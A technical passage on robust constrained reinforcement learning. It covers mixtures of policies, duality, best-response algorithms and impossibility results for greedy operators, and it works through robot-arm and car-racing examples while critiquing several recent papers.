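At a threshold of 9, no policy satisfies the constraint strictly, so Slater's condition fails. Strong duality still holds, with a multiplier of 4/3, because the list is finite and the duality theorem for linear programs requires only that some mixture be feasible. In an infinite class, there may be no best multiplier when Slater's condition fails. Suppose that for every $u$ from 0 to 1 there is a policy with utility $u$ and reward $\sqrt{1-u}$, and that the threshold is 1. The best feasible reward is 0, but the best Lagrangian value is $1/(4\lambda)$ for any $\lambda\ge\tfrac12$, which approaches 0 only as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

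### When the draw is hidden

The linear program above uses the average of the policies' separate worst cases, as if the adversary knew which policy the agent had drawn. If the uncertainty set is a short list of models and the draw is hidden from the adversary, a slightly larger linear program gives a better answer. It needs the value of every policy in every model. Here is one way in which the three controllers could have the worst-case values above:

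| Controller | Reward, slippery pads | Reward, sticky pads | Utility, slippery pads | Utility, sticky pads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Steady | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Gentle | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 |

With $r_{ik}$ and $c_{ik}$ for the values of policy $i$ in model $k$, the program is to maximise $t$ subject to

$$\sum_i\alpha_i r_{ik}\ge t\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i\alpha_i c_{ik}\ge 5\quad\text{for every model }k.$$

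The best weights are now one half each on fast and steady. This mixture has a utility of 6 with slippery pads and 5 with sticky ones, and its worst-case reward is 8.5 instead of 7.75. The reward improves because the steady controller, whose utility is lowest with slippery pads, has a utility of 8 with sticky ones and can offset more of the fast controller's shortfall there. If the adversary does know the draw, the same mixture has a utility of only 4 and violates the constraint.

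### The published result for finite policy spaces

Ganguly and Ghosh study this setting in a separate paper, *Iteration Complexity for Robust CMDP for Finite Policy Space* (IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, 2025). *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) cites it as evidence that restricting the policy class can restore strong duality. The three controllers have a duality gap of 0.75 without mixtures, so a finite policy class alone does not guarantee strong duality. A strong duality result for finite classes must allow mixtures or assume more about the policies.

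The conference paper also concerns the number of iterations, as its title indicates. The rates in the same researchers' other papers cannot replace its own, because they hold for different classes of policies. Ganguly and colleagues compare against all Markovian policies, and the sample bound in the later paper by Ganguly and Ghosh is for a class that includes policies with memory.

### What a longer list costs

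A list of $N$ policies requires $N$ robust evaluations. Kitamura and colleagues prove that their search over all randomised stationary policies needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\varepsilon^{-4}$ is 10,000, before any constants. Evaluating twenty controllers takes far less computation than this search, but it finds only the best mixture of those twenty. Evaluating all 1,048,576 deterministic policies of the ten-state arm probably takes at least as much computation as the search.

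Some guarantees for finite lists contain only the logarithm of $N$, which can make long lists look cheaper than they are. One source of the logarithm is the multiplicative weights method, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied to repeated games in the 1990s. It approaches the best mixture gradually:

1. Give every policy the weight $1/N$ and choose an upper limit $\Lambda$ for the multiplier.
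2. Set the multiplier to 0 if the current mixture meets the threshold, and to $\Lambda$ if it doesn't.
3. Multiply the weight of each policy by $e^{\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is its Lagrangian value at this multiplier and $\eta$ is a step size. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds and average the weights over the rounds.

If $R$ is the largest difference between two policies' Lagrangian values within a round, then with the best step size the averaged mixture is within

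$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

of the optimal value, even at the least favourable multiplier between 0 and $\Lambda$. The logarithm appears because the best policy starts with a weight of $1/N$, which then grows exponentially. For the three controllers and $\Lambda=2$, the difference $R$ is 7, and an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 2,700 rounds. The resulting mixture earns at least 7.65 and misses the threshold by at most 0.08. With a million policies and the same $R$, the number of rounds would be about 13 times as large.

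But every round uses the values of all the policies, so the method still needs $N$ robust evaluations before it starts. Once those values are available, the linear program gives the exact answer immediately. The logarithm can even disappear from the number of rounds if the policy side puts all its weight on the best policy in each round. Zhang and colleagues show that a number of rounds of order $1/\omega^2$ then brings the duality gap below $\omega$, provided that the best response is exact. For a listed set, an exact best response is simply the largest of $N$ known numbers. (Ganguly and Ghosh write that Zhang and colleagues give no iteration complexity, but this bound is in their appendix.)

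The logarithm of $N$ also appears in the number of samples when the team has to estimate the values by simulation. The reason is a selection effect. Suppose that twenty controllers all fall just short of the threshold and that each has a 5% chance of appearing feasible through a lucky estimate. If the estimates are independent, at least one controller will appear feasible with probability 64%. The estimates must therefore be accurate for all the controllers at once. For $M$ values, each estimated from $n$ independent episodes with totals between 0 and $B$, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees errors of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, with probability $1-\delta$, if

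$$n\ge\frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* (Sengupta, Liu et al., 2026) uses a bound of this form, with $\ln(2T/\delta)$ as the last factor, to select one of $T$ trained policies.

Suppose the team evaluates each controller at two friction values, with totals between 0 and 20, an allowed error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Three controllers have twelve values to estimate, and the bound is about 123,000 episodes for each controller at each friction value. The bound rises to about 161,000 for twenty controllers and about 379,000 for a million. Going from three controllers to a million roughly triples the episodes per controller, but raises the total from about 740,000 to about 800 billion, because each controller needs its own episodes.

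The total grows with $\ln N$ only if the team uses the same data to evaluate every policy. This is possible when states and actions are finite and the team samples next states from the nominal model for every state and action. The team can then compute each listed policy's robust value from the same estimated model. Ganguly and Ghosh reuse samples in this way across their grid of remaining utility budgets, so the number of budget levels affects the sample bound only through a logarithm. If the list contains all deterministic stationary policies, $\ln N$ equals the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions, or 13.9 for the ten-state arm. A moderate amount of data is therefore enough to estimate the values of all million policies at once, but the team must still compute a robust value for each one.

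The linear program also needs a safety margin for estimation errors. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, the team can raise the threshold from 5 to 5.1, and the mixture will certainly have a true utility of at least 5 and a true reward of at least 7.4. The loss in reward is at most $2\varepsilon(1+\lambda)$, or 0.35 in this example. If two neighbouring policies on the string have almost the same utility but very different rewards, the multiplier is large and the same estimation error lowers the reward much more.

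### What the guarantee covers in use

The mixture of fast and steady has a guaranteed utility of 5, but a controller whose guaranteed utility is 2 runs one episode in four. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as limitations of their method that mixtures may be inefficient and have a large variance when resources are limited, and that a single policy from the mixture might violate the constraints if an agent always ran it. They regard the constraints in their car-racing experiment as hard, but they measured constraint satisfaction for the mixture of 25 policies, so the published results do not show how many of the 25 would satisfy the constraints individually.

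The variance matters most when there are few episodes. In ten episodes, there is a 47% chance of drawing the fast controller at least three times, which brings the average of the guaranteed utilities below 5. The standard deviation of that average is 0.55 after ten episodes and 0.17 after a hundred. Utility also varies between episodes under a single controller, since even the steady controller's 6 is an expected value.

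A fixed schedule can remove the variance that comes from drawing a controller at random. The arm could run the fast controller in every fourth episode and the steady one in the other three. A predictable order does not weaken the guarantee, because the weights of 1/4 and 3/4 already allow for an adversary that knows which controller is running. The expected utility then averages at least 5 over every block of four episodes, as long as each episode starts afresh. For the half-and-half mixture, which relies on a hidden draw, a schedule works if the friction stays the same throughout but can fail if the friction varies in step with the schedule.

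Neither a rota nor a random draw helps if the constraint must hold in each episode separately. A monthly energy budget can be met on average over episodes, but a limit on the force against a person's hand must hold in every episode. Ganguly and Ghosh make a similar point about actions: if the agent mixes an unsafe action with a safe one to satisfy the constraint on average, the violation occurs at the next step whenever it takes the unsafe action. With whole policies, the violation occurs in the episodes where the fast controller is drawn. If the guarantee has to hold after the draw, every policy in the mixture must be feasible by itself. The best mixture is then the steady controller alone, with a reward of 7.

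### Violations that cancel out

With several constraints, a mixture can be feasible even if none of its policies is. Suppose one policy has utilities 0 and 10, another has 10 and 0, and both thresholds are 5. An even mixture meets both constraints exactly, though every episode violates one of them. This can't happen with a single constraint, because an average of at least 5 requires at least one policy with 5 or more.

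Sengupta and colleagues call the phenomenon error cancellation. They illustrate it with a mixture that alternates between a danger zone on the left and one on the right, and so appears, on average, to stay in the safe region between them. They apply their method to a simulated warehouse, where a program chooses containers, called totes, for people and robots to empty or fill. The program aims to empty as many totes per hour as possible under four constraints, including limits on the workload at human and robot stations. The problem has no uncertainty set, but the method likewise returns a mixture whose guarantee holds only on average. Across 20 random seeds, however, training consistently produced single policies that met all four constraints. A representative one emptied 20.5 totes per hour, compared with 9.2 for random actions and 61.8 for a policy trained without constraints, which greatly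 exceeded the capacity of the human stations. These results are encouraging for that warehouse, but they don't guarantee that training will produce such policies for other problems.

One remedy is to add up only the shortfalls, so that surpluses cannot cancel them. In their work on learning against an adversary, Ganguly and colleagues use $\sum_t(b-V_t)_+$, where $V_t$ is the utility value in episode $t$ and $(x)_+$ is the larger of $x$ and 0. They point out that the usual sum, $\sum_t(b-V_t)$, can be zero even if half of the episodes violate the constraint, because surpluses in the other half offset the shortfalls. For the mixture of fast and steady, the usual measure is $\tfrac14\cdot 3-\tfrac34\cdot 1=0$, whereas the stricter one is $\tfrac14\cdot 3=0.75$.

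For a listed set, the stricter measure fits into the same linear program, because the shortfall $(b-c_i)_+$ of each policy is a known number. The team can add the constraint

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,(b-c_i)_+\le\tau$$

and choose the tolerance $\tau$. In the example, the best reward is $7+\tau$ for tolerances up to 0.75. At $\tau=0$ only policies that are feasible by themselves can have positive weight, and at 0.75 the original mixture returns. A tolerance of 0.3 would allow the fast controller in one episode out of ten and earn 7.3.

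### Extracting a single policy

If the team can deploy only one policy, the best choice is the feasible policy on the list with the highest robust reward. In the example, this is the steady controller, whose robust reward is 0.75 lower than the mixture's, a difference equal to the duality gap. With several constraints, the list may contain no feasible policy even though a feasible mixture exists.

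Sengupta and colleagues propose a theorem for extracting a single policy from a training run. They replace the Lagrangian with a version that gives no credit for surplus utility. In the notation used here, with one constraint, it is

$$L_+(\mu,\lambda)=V_r(\mu)-\lambda\,\big(b-V_c(\mu)\big)_+.$$

Training produces one policy per round, and the rule keeps the one with the highest estimated $L_+$ at the average multiplier. With high probability, its value is at least the optimal value of the game minus $\nu+2\varepsilon+J$. Here $\nu$ measures how far the mixture is from an equilibrium, $\varepsilon$ is the estimation error, and $J$ is the difference between the mixture's $L_+$ and the average $L_+$ of its policies. $J$ arises because surpluses and shortfalls cancel in the mixture's value but not in the values of the individual policies.

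A policy with a high $L_+$ can still be infeasible, as the three controllers show. The optimal value of the game is 7.75, and every multiplier from 0.75 upwards is optimal. At 0.75, the fast controller has $L_+=10-0.75\cdot 3=7.75$ and the steady one has 7, so the rule selects the fast controller, which misses the threshold by 3. The steady controller has a higher $L_+$ than the fast one only at multipliers above 1. A user of the rule therefore has to check separately that the selected policy satisfies the constraints.

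The second part of the theorem states that if the selected candidate is itself a mixture, some policy in that mixture satisfies the same bound. The proof of this part wrongly treats $L_+$ as linear in the weights. At a multiplier of 1, the mixture of fast and steady has a value of 7.75, but neither controller has a value above 7. If training returns this mixture in every round, $\nu$ and $J$ are both zero, so with exact evaluation the bound would require one of the two controllers to reach 7.75. The first part of the theorem does not depend on the linearity assumption.

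### Why merging the policies is unsafe

Another way to obtain a single policy is to merge the mixture's members by averaging their behaviour in each state. Sengupta and colleagues do this in their extraction method by averaging occupancy measures and converting the result into one randomised policy. This step is valid for a single transition model, but with an uncertainty set the merged policy can violate a constraint that the mixture satisfies.

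Suppose a careful policy always brings the rod to the rim of the hole and then eases off, for a utility of 10. A bold policy takes a risky route and pushes at the rim, for a utility of 4, but if it drops the rod on the way, the utility is 0. The risky route succeeds half the time in the simulator, and its success probability ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 over the uncertainty set. The careful policy therefore has a robust utility of 10 and the bold policy has 1, so an even mixture of the two has 5.5. Assume that the threshold is also 5.5.

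In the simulator, two thirds of the mixture's visits to the rim come from the careful policy. The merged policy therefore chooses each route with probability 1/2 and eases off at the rim with probability 2/3, which gives an average utility of 8 per visit. It reaches the rim in 75% of episodes, so its utility is 6, the same as the mixture's. In the worst model it reaches the rim in 62.5% of episodes, and its utility is 5, below the threshold. To match the mixture there, it would have to ease off with probability 4/5, because fewer of the mixture's visits come from the bold policy. Averaging the action probabilities directly gives an even lower utility there, about 4.4.

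Remembering the route would solve the problem, but the two-state example by Ma and colleagues shows that without memory, no correction of the probabilities works in general.

The team can still add a merged policy to the list once it has computed that policy's own robust values. It can then use the multiplier to check whether the addition helps. For the three controllers, the multiplier is 0.75, and a new policy can improve the best mixture only if its Lagrangian value at that multiplier is above 7.75. A policy with reward 8 and utility 5 has a value of 8, so it passes this test. One with reward 6 and utility 7 has a value of 7.5 and would not improve the mixture.

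## When the policies are too many to list: solving by repeated best responses

The multiplier test at the end of the last example works without a list of policies. A program can search the whole policy class for the policy with the highest Lagrangian value at the current multiplier. If that policy beats the current mixture, the program adds it to the mixture; otherwise, the mixture is optimal for the entire class. The class can be infinite because the program stores only the policies that the search returns. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues works this way, and the search is almost all of the difficulty.

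### A game between policies and multipliers

The algorithm starts from some multipliers $\lambda_1$ and a tolerance $\omega$. Round $t$ has six steps:

1. Find a best response $\pi_t$, a policy that maximises $L(\pi,\lambda_t)$.
2. Form the mixture $\hat\pi_t$ that gives equal weight to $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t$, and the average $\hat\lambda_t$ of the multipliers so far.
3. Compute $L_{\max}$, the highest Lagrangian value that any policy reaches at $\hat\lambda_t$. This takes a second best response.
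4. Compute $L_{\min}$, the lowest Lagrangian value of $\hat\pi_t$ over all allowed multipliers.
5. If $L_{\max}-L_{\min}<\omega$, stop and return $\hat\pi_t$.
6. Otherwise update the multipliers with a no-regret rule and go on to the next round.

A rule has no regret if, per round, it does almost as well in the long run as the best fixed multipliers chosen in hindsight. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues use exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each multiplier by a factor that depends on the latest policy's shortfall:

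$$\lambda_{t+1,i}=B\,\frac{\lambda_{t,i}\,e^{\eta\,(b_i-V_{c_i}(\pi_t))}}{\sum_j\lambda_{t,j}\,e^{\eta\,(b_j-V_{c_j}(\pi_t))}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $B$ an upper limit. The sum includes one dummy constraint whose shortfall is always zero. All $m+1$ multipliers add up to $B$, so the real ones can add up to anything between 0 and $B$. (The pseudo-code in the appendix by Zhang and colleagues has the opposite sign in the exponent, which matches the sign of their Lagrangian. Taken literally, it would lower the multiplier of a violated constraint.)

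The two-state example of home and away, with its utility threshold of 1/9, illustrates the algorithm for $B=5$, $\eta=1$ and $\omega=0.01$. The multiplier starts at 2.5, slightly above the optimal 27/11, so the best response is always to try to leave. That policy exceeds the threshold by 1/9, so the multiplier falls to 2.36, and the best response becomes always to stay. After these two rounds, the mixture is exactly the optimal one, half staying and half leaving, which earns 1.727. The average multiplier is 2.43, which gives $L_{\max}=1.730$. The gap of 0.003 is below $\omega$, so the algorithm stops.

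The example takes only two rounds, which is unusually few, because the weights are equal and the starting point is lucky. It still shows why the algorithm returns the average rather than the latest policy. The latest policy has zero utility, and if the rounds continued, the best response would keep switching between the two extremes.

The stopping test is also a certificate. $L_{\max}$ can't be below the best feasible reward $v$, since it is a value of the dual problem. $L_{\min}$ can't be above the mixture's own reward, since zero multipliers are allowed. A gap below $\omega$ therefore means that the mixture earns at least $v-\omega$. Its largest shortfall $s$ is limited too. If the optimal multipliers add up to $\Lambda^*<B$, then strong duality gives

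$$s\le\frac{\omega}{B-\Lambda^*}.$$

In the two-state example, a gap of 0.01 would guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.004. This assumes exact values. If the solver misses the best policy, $L_{\max}$ is too low and the test passes too early.

Hoang Le, Cameron Voloshin and Yisong Yue used an earlier, non-robust version of this scheme in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) to learn from a fixed set of recorded data while keeping several costs below their limits. They treated the problem as a repeated game, following Freund and Schapire, and made the policy class convex by extending it to ensembles of learned policies. For given multipliers, finding the best response is a standard reinforcement learning problem with the single cost $c+\lambda^\top g$, where $g$ lists the constrained costs. Zhang and colleagues, including Yue, also credit *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*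 (2019), by Sobhan Miryoosefi and colleagues, for the use of mixtures and the game formulation.

The modular design is a great advantage when there is a single known model. Liu, Yang and Vaswani, in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, propose a modular framework that can use any solver for unconstrained problems as a black box. The robust version has the same steps in its loop, but no standard solver can carry out the first step.

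### Counting the rounds

The number of rounds follows from a short chain of inequalities. Because the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, its value at $\hat\lambda_T$ is the average of its values at $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_T$. Hence

$$L_{\max}=\max_\pi\frac1T\sum_t L(\pi,\lambda_t)\le\frac1T\sum_t L(\pi_t,\lambda_t)\le\min_\lambda\frac1T\sum_t L(\pi_t,\lambda)+\frac{\text{regret}}{T}=L_{\min}+\frac{\text{regret}}{T}.$$

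The first inequality holds because $\pi_t$ is a best response to $\lambda_t$. The second is the definition of regret. The last equality needs the mixture's value to be the average of its policies' values. With the best step size, the standard regret bound for exponentiated gradient then gives

$$L_{\max}-L_{\min}\le B\,D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m+1)}{2T}},$$

where $D$ is the largest difference within a round between two constraint margins, with the dummy's zero among them.

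The number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of policies, because the weights here are on the constraints. The multiplicative weights method for listed sets put a weight on every policy, so its rounds grew with $\ln N$. In the car-racing task that Zhang and colleagues use, a state is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, and a deterministic policy assigns one of 12 actions to every possible image. Even the logarithm of the number of such policies has more than 66,000 digits. Going from one constraint to a hundred multiplies the number of rounds by only about 6.7.

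The limit $B$ matters far more, because the number of rounds grows with its square. $B$ has to exceed the optimal multipliers, which Slater's condition bounded by 1,000 for $\gamma=0.99$ and a margin of 0.1. In that example, utility values range up to 100, and reaching an accuracy of 1 takes up to 3.5 billion rounds, each with two best responses, though the stopping test usually ends the loop much sooner. If the best responses fall short of the maximum by at most $\delta$ in every round, the error bound grows by at most $\delta$.

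### Why the best response is hard

Ganguly and colleagues point out that robust value iteration fails on the combined signal $r+\lambda c$ because reward and utility can have different worst models. A small example shows this failure.

After the arm lifts a rod, it sits either straight or crooked in the grip. The probability that it is crooked is uncertain, between 0.25 and 0.75. If the rod is straight, the arm inserts it for a reward of 1. If it is crooked, the arm can either force it in, also for a reward of 1, or put it down gently for a utility of 1. The episode then ends. We set $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, and omit the constant $\lambda b$ because it is the same for every policy.

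| Choice when the rod is crooked | Lagrangian value, straight | Lagrangian value, crooked | Robust reward at the start | Robust utility at the start | Lagrangian value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force it in | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Put it down | 1 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The two policies tie in both later situations, but one is worth twice as much as the other at the start. If the arm always forces the crooked rod in, it earns 1 either way, so the uncertainty does no harm. If it puts the rod down, the worst model for the reward makes crooked rods common, while the worst model for the utility makes them rare. The Lagrangian counts both worst cases, even though no single model can produce both.

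A Bellman equation works backwards from the values of later states. That is impossible here, because a combined value of 1 at the crooked state could be reward or utility, and the value at the start depends on which. Suppose putting the rod down gives a utility of 1.2 instead. Value iteration on the combined signal then selects this action in the crooked state, because 1.2 is greater than 1, and computes a value of 0.945 at the start. The true value of this choice at the start is 0.495, whereas forcing the rod in would give 0.9.

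So the best action in a state depends on where the episode began. The best response is to put the rod down if the episode starts with a crooked rod, and to force the rod in if it starts with the lift.

### An operator that can evaluate but not improve

Zhang and colleagues look for a replacement for the Bellman equation. They start from the nominal model $P^o$ and correct for the worst case of each signal separately. With the sign that suits utilities above a threshold, and for a deterministic policy $\pi$ with $a=\pi(s)$, their consistency operator is

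$$[\mathcal{T}^\pi v](s)=(r+\lambda c)(s,a)+\gamma\langle P^o_{s,a},v\rangle+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\langle P_{s,a}-P^o_{s,a},V_r^\pi\rangle+\gamma\lambda\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\langle P_{s,a}-P^o_{s,a},V_c^\pi\rangle,$$

where $\langle P,v\rangle$ is the average of $v$ over next states. The first two terms are an ordinary Bellman update in the simulator. The other two are the losses that the worst models inflict on reward and utility. They don't contain $v$, so they cancel when we subtract the updates of two different functions $v$ and $v'$. The difference shrinks by a factor $\gamma$, and repeated updates converge to $V_r^\pi+\lambda V_c^\pi$.

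This helps little with evaluation, because the operator already contains the two robust values it is supposed to combine. According to a footnote in the paper, the operator is not practical in this form. Improving a policy is the greater problem. Ordinary methods compare the actions in each state and take the best (the greedy choice). But the correction terms depend on the entire policy, so changing the action in one state alters them in others.

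The paper's general convergence result, Theorem 3.5, assumes an oracle for this step. If the improvement error is at most $\epsilon'$ and the evaluation error is at most $\epsilon$, the resulting policy's loss is at most $(2\epsilon\gamma+\epsilon')/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the limit. At $\gamma=0.95$, errors of 0.01 in both steps allow a loss of up to 11.6. The highest possible value is 20 when rewards are at most 1.

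The theorem also assumes that one policy is nearly the best choice in every state, and the paper acknowledges that such a policy may not exist. The appendix tries to avoid this problem by tracking only the average value over starting states, but this does not work as written. In the rod example, that average is the value at the lift, but updating it requires the values of the straight and crooked states. Two value functions that agree at the lift and differ elsewhere give different updates, so the proposed operator on a single number is not well defined.

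### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Could a cleverer operator restore the greedy choice? Theorem 5.4 of Zhang and colleagues gives a negative answer for operators with two properties. One is linearity in the policy,

$$[\mathcal{T}^\pi v](s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,f(v)(s,a),$$

with a function $f$ that does not depend on $\pi$. Comparing the numbers $f(v)(s,a)$ is then enough to find the best action. The other is that the operator shrinks differences by $\gamma$ and has the Lagrangian value $v^\pi=V_r^\pi+\lambda V_c^\pi$ of every policy as its unique fixed point. No operator has both properties for every robust constrained problem and every multiplier.

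The proof compares two policies. If such an operator existed, the triangle inequality would give

$$|v^{\pi_1}(s)-v^{\pi_2}(s)|\le\gamma\max_{s'}|v^{\pi_1}(s')-v^{\pi_2}(s')|+\Big|\sum_a\big(\pi_1(a|s)-\pi_2(a|s)\big)f(v^{\pi_2})(s,a)\Big|.$$

In a state where the two policies act alike, the last term vanishes, so the inequality requires their values there to differ by less than their largest difference in any state. The effect of different later actions on the values must therefore shrink as it carries back to earlier states. The rod example violates this. Both policies act alike at the start, where their values differ by 0.45, and their values are equal everywhere else, so the inequality would require 0.45 to be at most 0.405.

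The rod example is needed because the paper's example relies on the wrong sign. With a plus in the Lagrangian, the two policies in the paper's example satisfy the inequality for every multiplier. The theorem still holds, and the rod example strengthens it slightly. Since the whole difference is at the start, no shrinking factor below 1 would be enough.

The theorem rules out only operators that store one number per state, are linear, and converge to the Lagrangian value. The paper extends the claim to all operators that permit greedy choices, using a lemma that replaces any such operator with a linear one. But the lemma shows only that the replacement has the same maximum over policies, not that it still converges to each policy's value, so the extension has a gap.

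The theorem does not apply to an operator that stores reward and utility separately. This operator is robust policy evaluation done twice, and it is linear and converges. But it provides no way to choose actions, because it's not clear which of two pairs of numbers is greater when their effect depends on earlier states.

The theorem also does not prove that computing a best response takes exponential time, since its proof contains no measure of computation. It rules out greedy policies, as the paper's section title, "intractability of greedy policies", indicates. It does not affect methods that follow gradients or never compute a best response. Zhang and colleagues name one such approach, epigraph methods, as a direction for future work. Kitamura and colleagues took that approach and present theirs as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP.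 Gradient methods can still get stuck, because a robust objective can have poor local optima for some uncertainty sets, even sets of only two models.

### A case that reduces to a shorter horizon

Zhang and colleagues do solve the best response for one family of uncertainty sets. In an R-contamination set, the next state follows the nominal model with probability $1-\beta$, and with probability $\beta$ the adversary picks it:

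$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\{(1-\beta)P^o_{s,a}+\beta q:\ q\text{ any distribution over states}\}.$$

The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value. The robust reward then satisfies

$$V_r^\pi(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\beta)\langle P^o_{s,a},V_r^\pi\rangle+\gamma\beta\min_{s'}V_r^\pi(s'),$$

and the utility obeys the same equation with its own minimum. The two minima may still lie in different states. To prevent this, the paper assumes a fail state, which the agent can never leave and where reward and utility are both zero. Since both signals are non-negative, no state is worse for either. The last term disappears from both equations, and their weighted sum is an ordinary Bellman equation with the reward $r+\lambda c$ and the discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$. Any standard solver can now compute the best response.

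The assumption works because it makes the worst models coincide. Whatever the policy, the adversary sends the agent to the fail state with probability $\beta$ at every step. The paper doesn't point out that both robust values are therefore ordinary values in a single model, which makes the problem an ordinary constrained MDP with a shorter horizon. Strong duality already holds for randomised stationary policies, and a single one of them is optimal, so the mixture is unnecessary. One can safely merge its policies by averaging their occupancy measures, provided these use the discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$.

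The added caution arises because the threshold does not shrink with the horizon. Suppose a car receives a utility of 1 for each step on which it brakes and must reach a utility value of 2. If it brakes at a steady rate, it must brake on 10% of steps at a discount factor of 0.95, 15% at 0.925 and 20% at 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues say that problems in practice commonly have a fail state of this kind, such as the end of a game in which the agent has lost everything. But the state must be the worst outcome for the reward and for every constraint. If the robot arm dropped the rod for good, the reward would end, but the contact force would stay at zero, so the utility would be as high as possible. The worst model for the reward would then make the drop more likely, while the worst model for the constraint would make it less likely. A reward for finishing the task and a constraint against damage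 will often conflict in this way.

The contamination model is also severe over long episodes. At $\beta=0.053$, the value that turns 0.95 into 0.90, the adversary ends about 99.5% of episodes within 100 steps. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.1$, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ falls from 100 steps to about 9, which is too short for a task whose reward comes at the end.

### The car-racing experiment

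Zhang and colleagues tested this solution on a simulated race car, using only images of the track as input. The car earns about 3.56 points for each of the track's 281 tiles it passes and loses 0.1 points at every step. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and each action combines a steering direction with a choice of gas and brake. Of the two constraints, "slow driving" requires enough braking and "edge driving" requires enough distance from the centre of the lane. Both compete with the aim of covering the track, though they are not safety rules in the usual sense.

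The team computed each best response with fitted Q iteration, which trains a neural network on recorded driving to predict the value of each action. They compared discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90. The first is the baseline without robustness and reproduces the algorithm of *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. The other two correspond to $\beta=0.026$ and $\beta=0.053$. After 25 rounds with each discount factor, they tested the resulting mixtures under altered engine power, inertia, braking strength and steering angle. They measured all values at the original discount factor of 0.95 and averaged them over three random seeds and a 1% window of the shift.

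The policies trained with smaller discount factors met the constraints under more of the shifts, and for some changes to the steering angle they also had higher reward. This is encouraging, since robustness usually lowers reward, but the evidence is modest. The team set the thresholds at 2 and 4 so that the baseline met the braking constraint and violated the edge constraint, which put the baseline at a disadvantage from the start. A fairer baseline would have been an ordinary constrained method with somewhat higher thresholds, because the robust method also works by requiring both utilities to exceed the thresholds at the original discount factor. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that the shorter horizon itself helped.

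The tested shifts also lie outside the uncertainty set. A contamination set leaves about 95% of the probability on the simulator's own next state, but in a deterministic physics engine, a different steering angle moves all of the probability to another state. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for these tests. Its assumptions also hold only roughly, because a car that stands still loses 0.1 points per step and is worse off than one in the fail state.

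The paper reports a duality gap below 0.01 after 25 rounds. The simulator precisely evaluated each policy the network found, but if the network missed a better policy at the average multiplier, $L_{\max}$ was too low and the true gap was larger than reported.

### Does the method extend to continuous states?

Zhang and colleagues assume finitely many states for simplicity. They say in a footnote that all results in the main text "should hold" for any closed and bounded state space of finite dimension, but they give no proof. In such a space, there are infinitely many policies even if we count only deterministic ones. For example, a policy that chooses between two actions based on a joint angle from 0 to 90 degrees can switch actions at any angle, any number of times.

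The footnote is right about the outer loop, because neither the duality of mixtures nor the bound on the rounds depends on the number of states or policies. An infinite class may have no exact best response, but it always has a response within $\delta$ of the supremum, and using it adds at most $\delta$ to the gap. The impossibility theorem also carries over. A finite set of points is closed and bounded, so the rod example is still a counterexample.

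The solved case also extends to continuous states, such as joint angles, if the set of actions is finite. Adding a fail state makes the problem an ordinary MDP, which by standard theory has an optimal deterministic policy under mild technical conditions. This policy is hard to compute because a program can't store a value for every joint angle. The program has to fit a formula or a neural network to data instead, so the best response is only approximate.

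Proposition D.3 in the appendix, adapted from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, gives a guarantee for this situation. The amount of data it requires grows with the complexity of the fitted functions, and its error term grows with a coefficient that measures how unevenly the data cover the states that policies visit. The reward loss contains the factor $1/(1-(1-\beta)\gamma)^3$, which is 8,000 when the effective discount factor $(1-\beta)\gamma$ is 0.95 and 1,000 when it is 0.90, so a shorter horizon makes learning easier as well as more cautious.

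The bound on constraint violation is less useful because it contains the term $2(\bar V+\omega)/B$, which stays above $2\bar G$ however large $B$ is. Here $\bar V=\bar R+B\bar G$, where $\bar R$ and $\bar G$ are the bounds on reward and utility. With exact values, the argument for the stopping test gives a violation that shrinks with $\omega$.

For other uncertainty sets, the footnote extends a framework whose central step is already missing for finite states.

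### Few samples, given an oracle

Ganguly and Ghosh cite an earlier result that needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, if the difficulty of computing a best response is set aside. Arnob Ghosh's *Sample Complexity for Obtaining Sub-optimality and Violation Bound for Distributionally Robust Constrained MDP* (Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop, 2024) bounds both the loss of reward and the constraint violation, using policies that depend only on the current state as the comparison class. The result relies on a policy-optimisation oracle, a subroutine that returns an optimal policy, which Ganguly and Ghosh call generally impractical. This is a much stronger assumption than the evaluation oracle of Kitamura and colleagues.

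A short calculation shows why the rate is plausible even for an infinite class. Estimate the nominal model from $N$ simulated transitions for every state and action, and suppose that each estimated distribution is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the true one. If the uncertainty set is a total variation ball, moving its centre by $\delta$ changes the worst-case average of any value function by at most $\delta$ times the function's range. Over the whole episode, with rewards between 0 and 1, the robust value of a policy changes by at most

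$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

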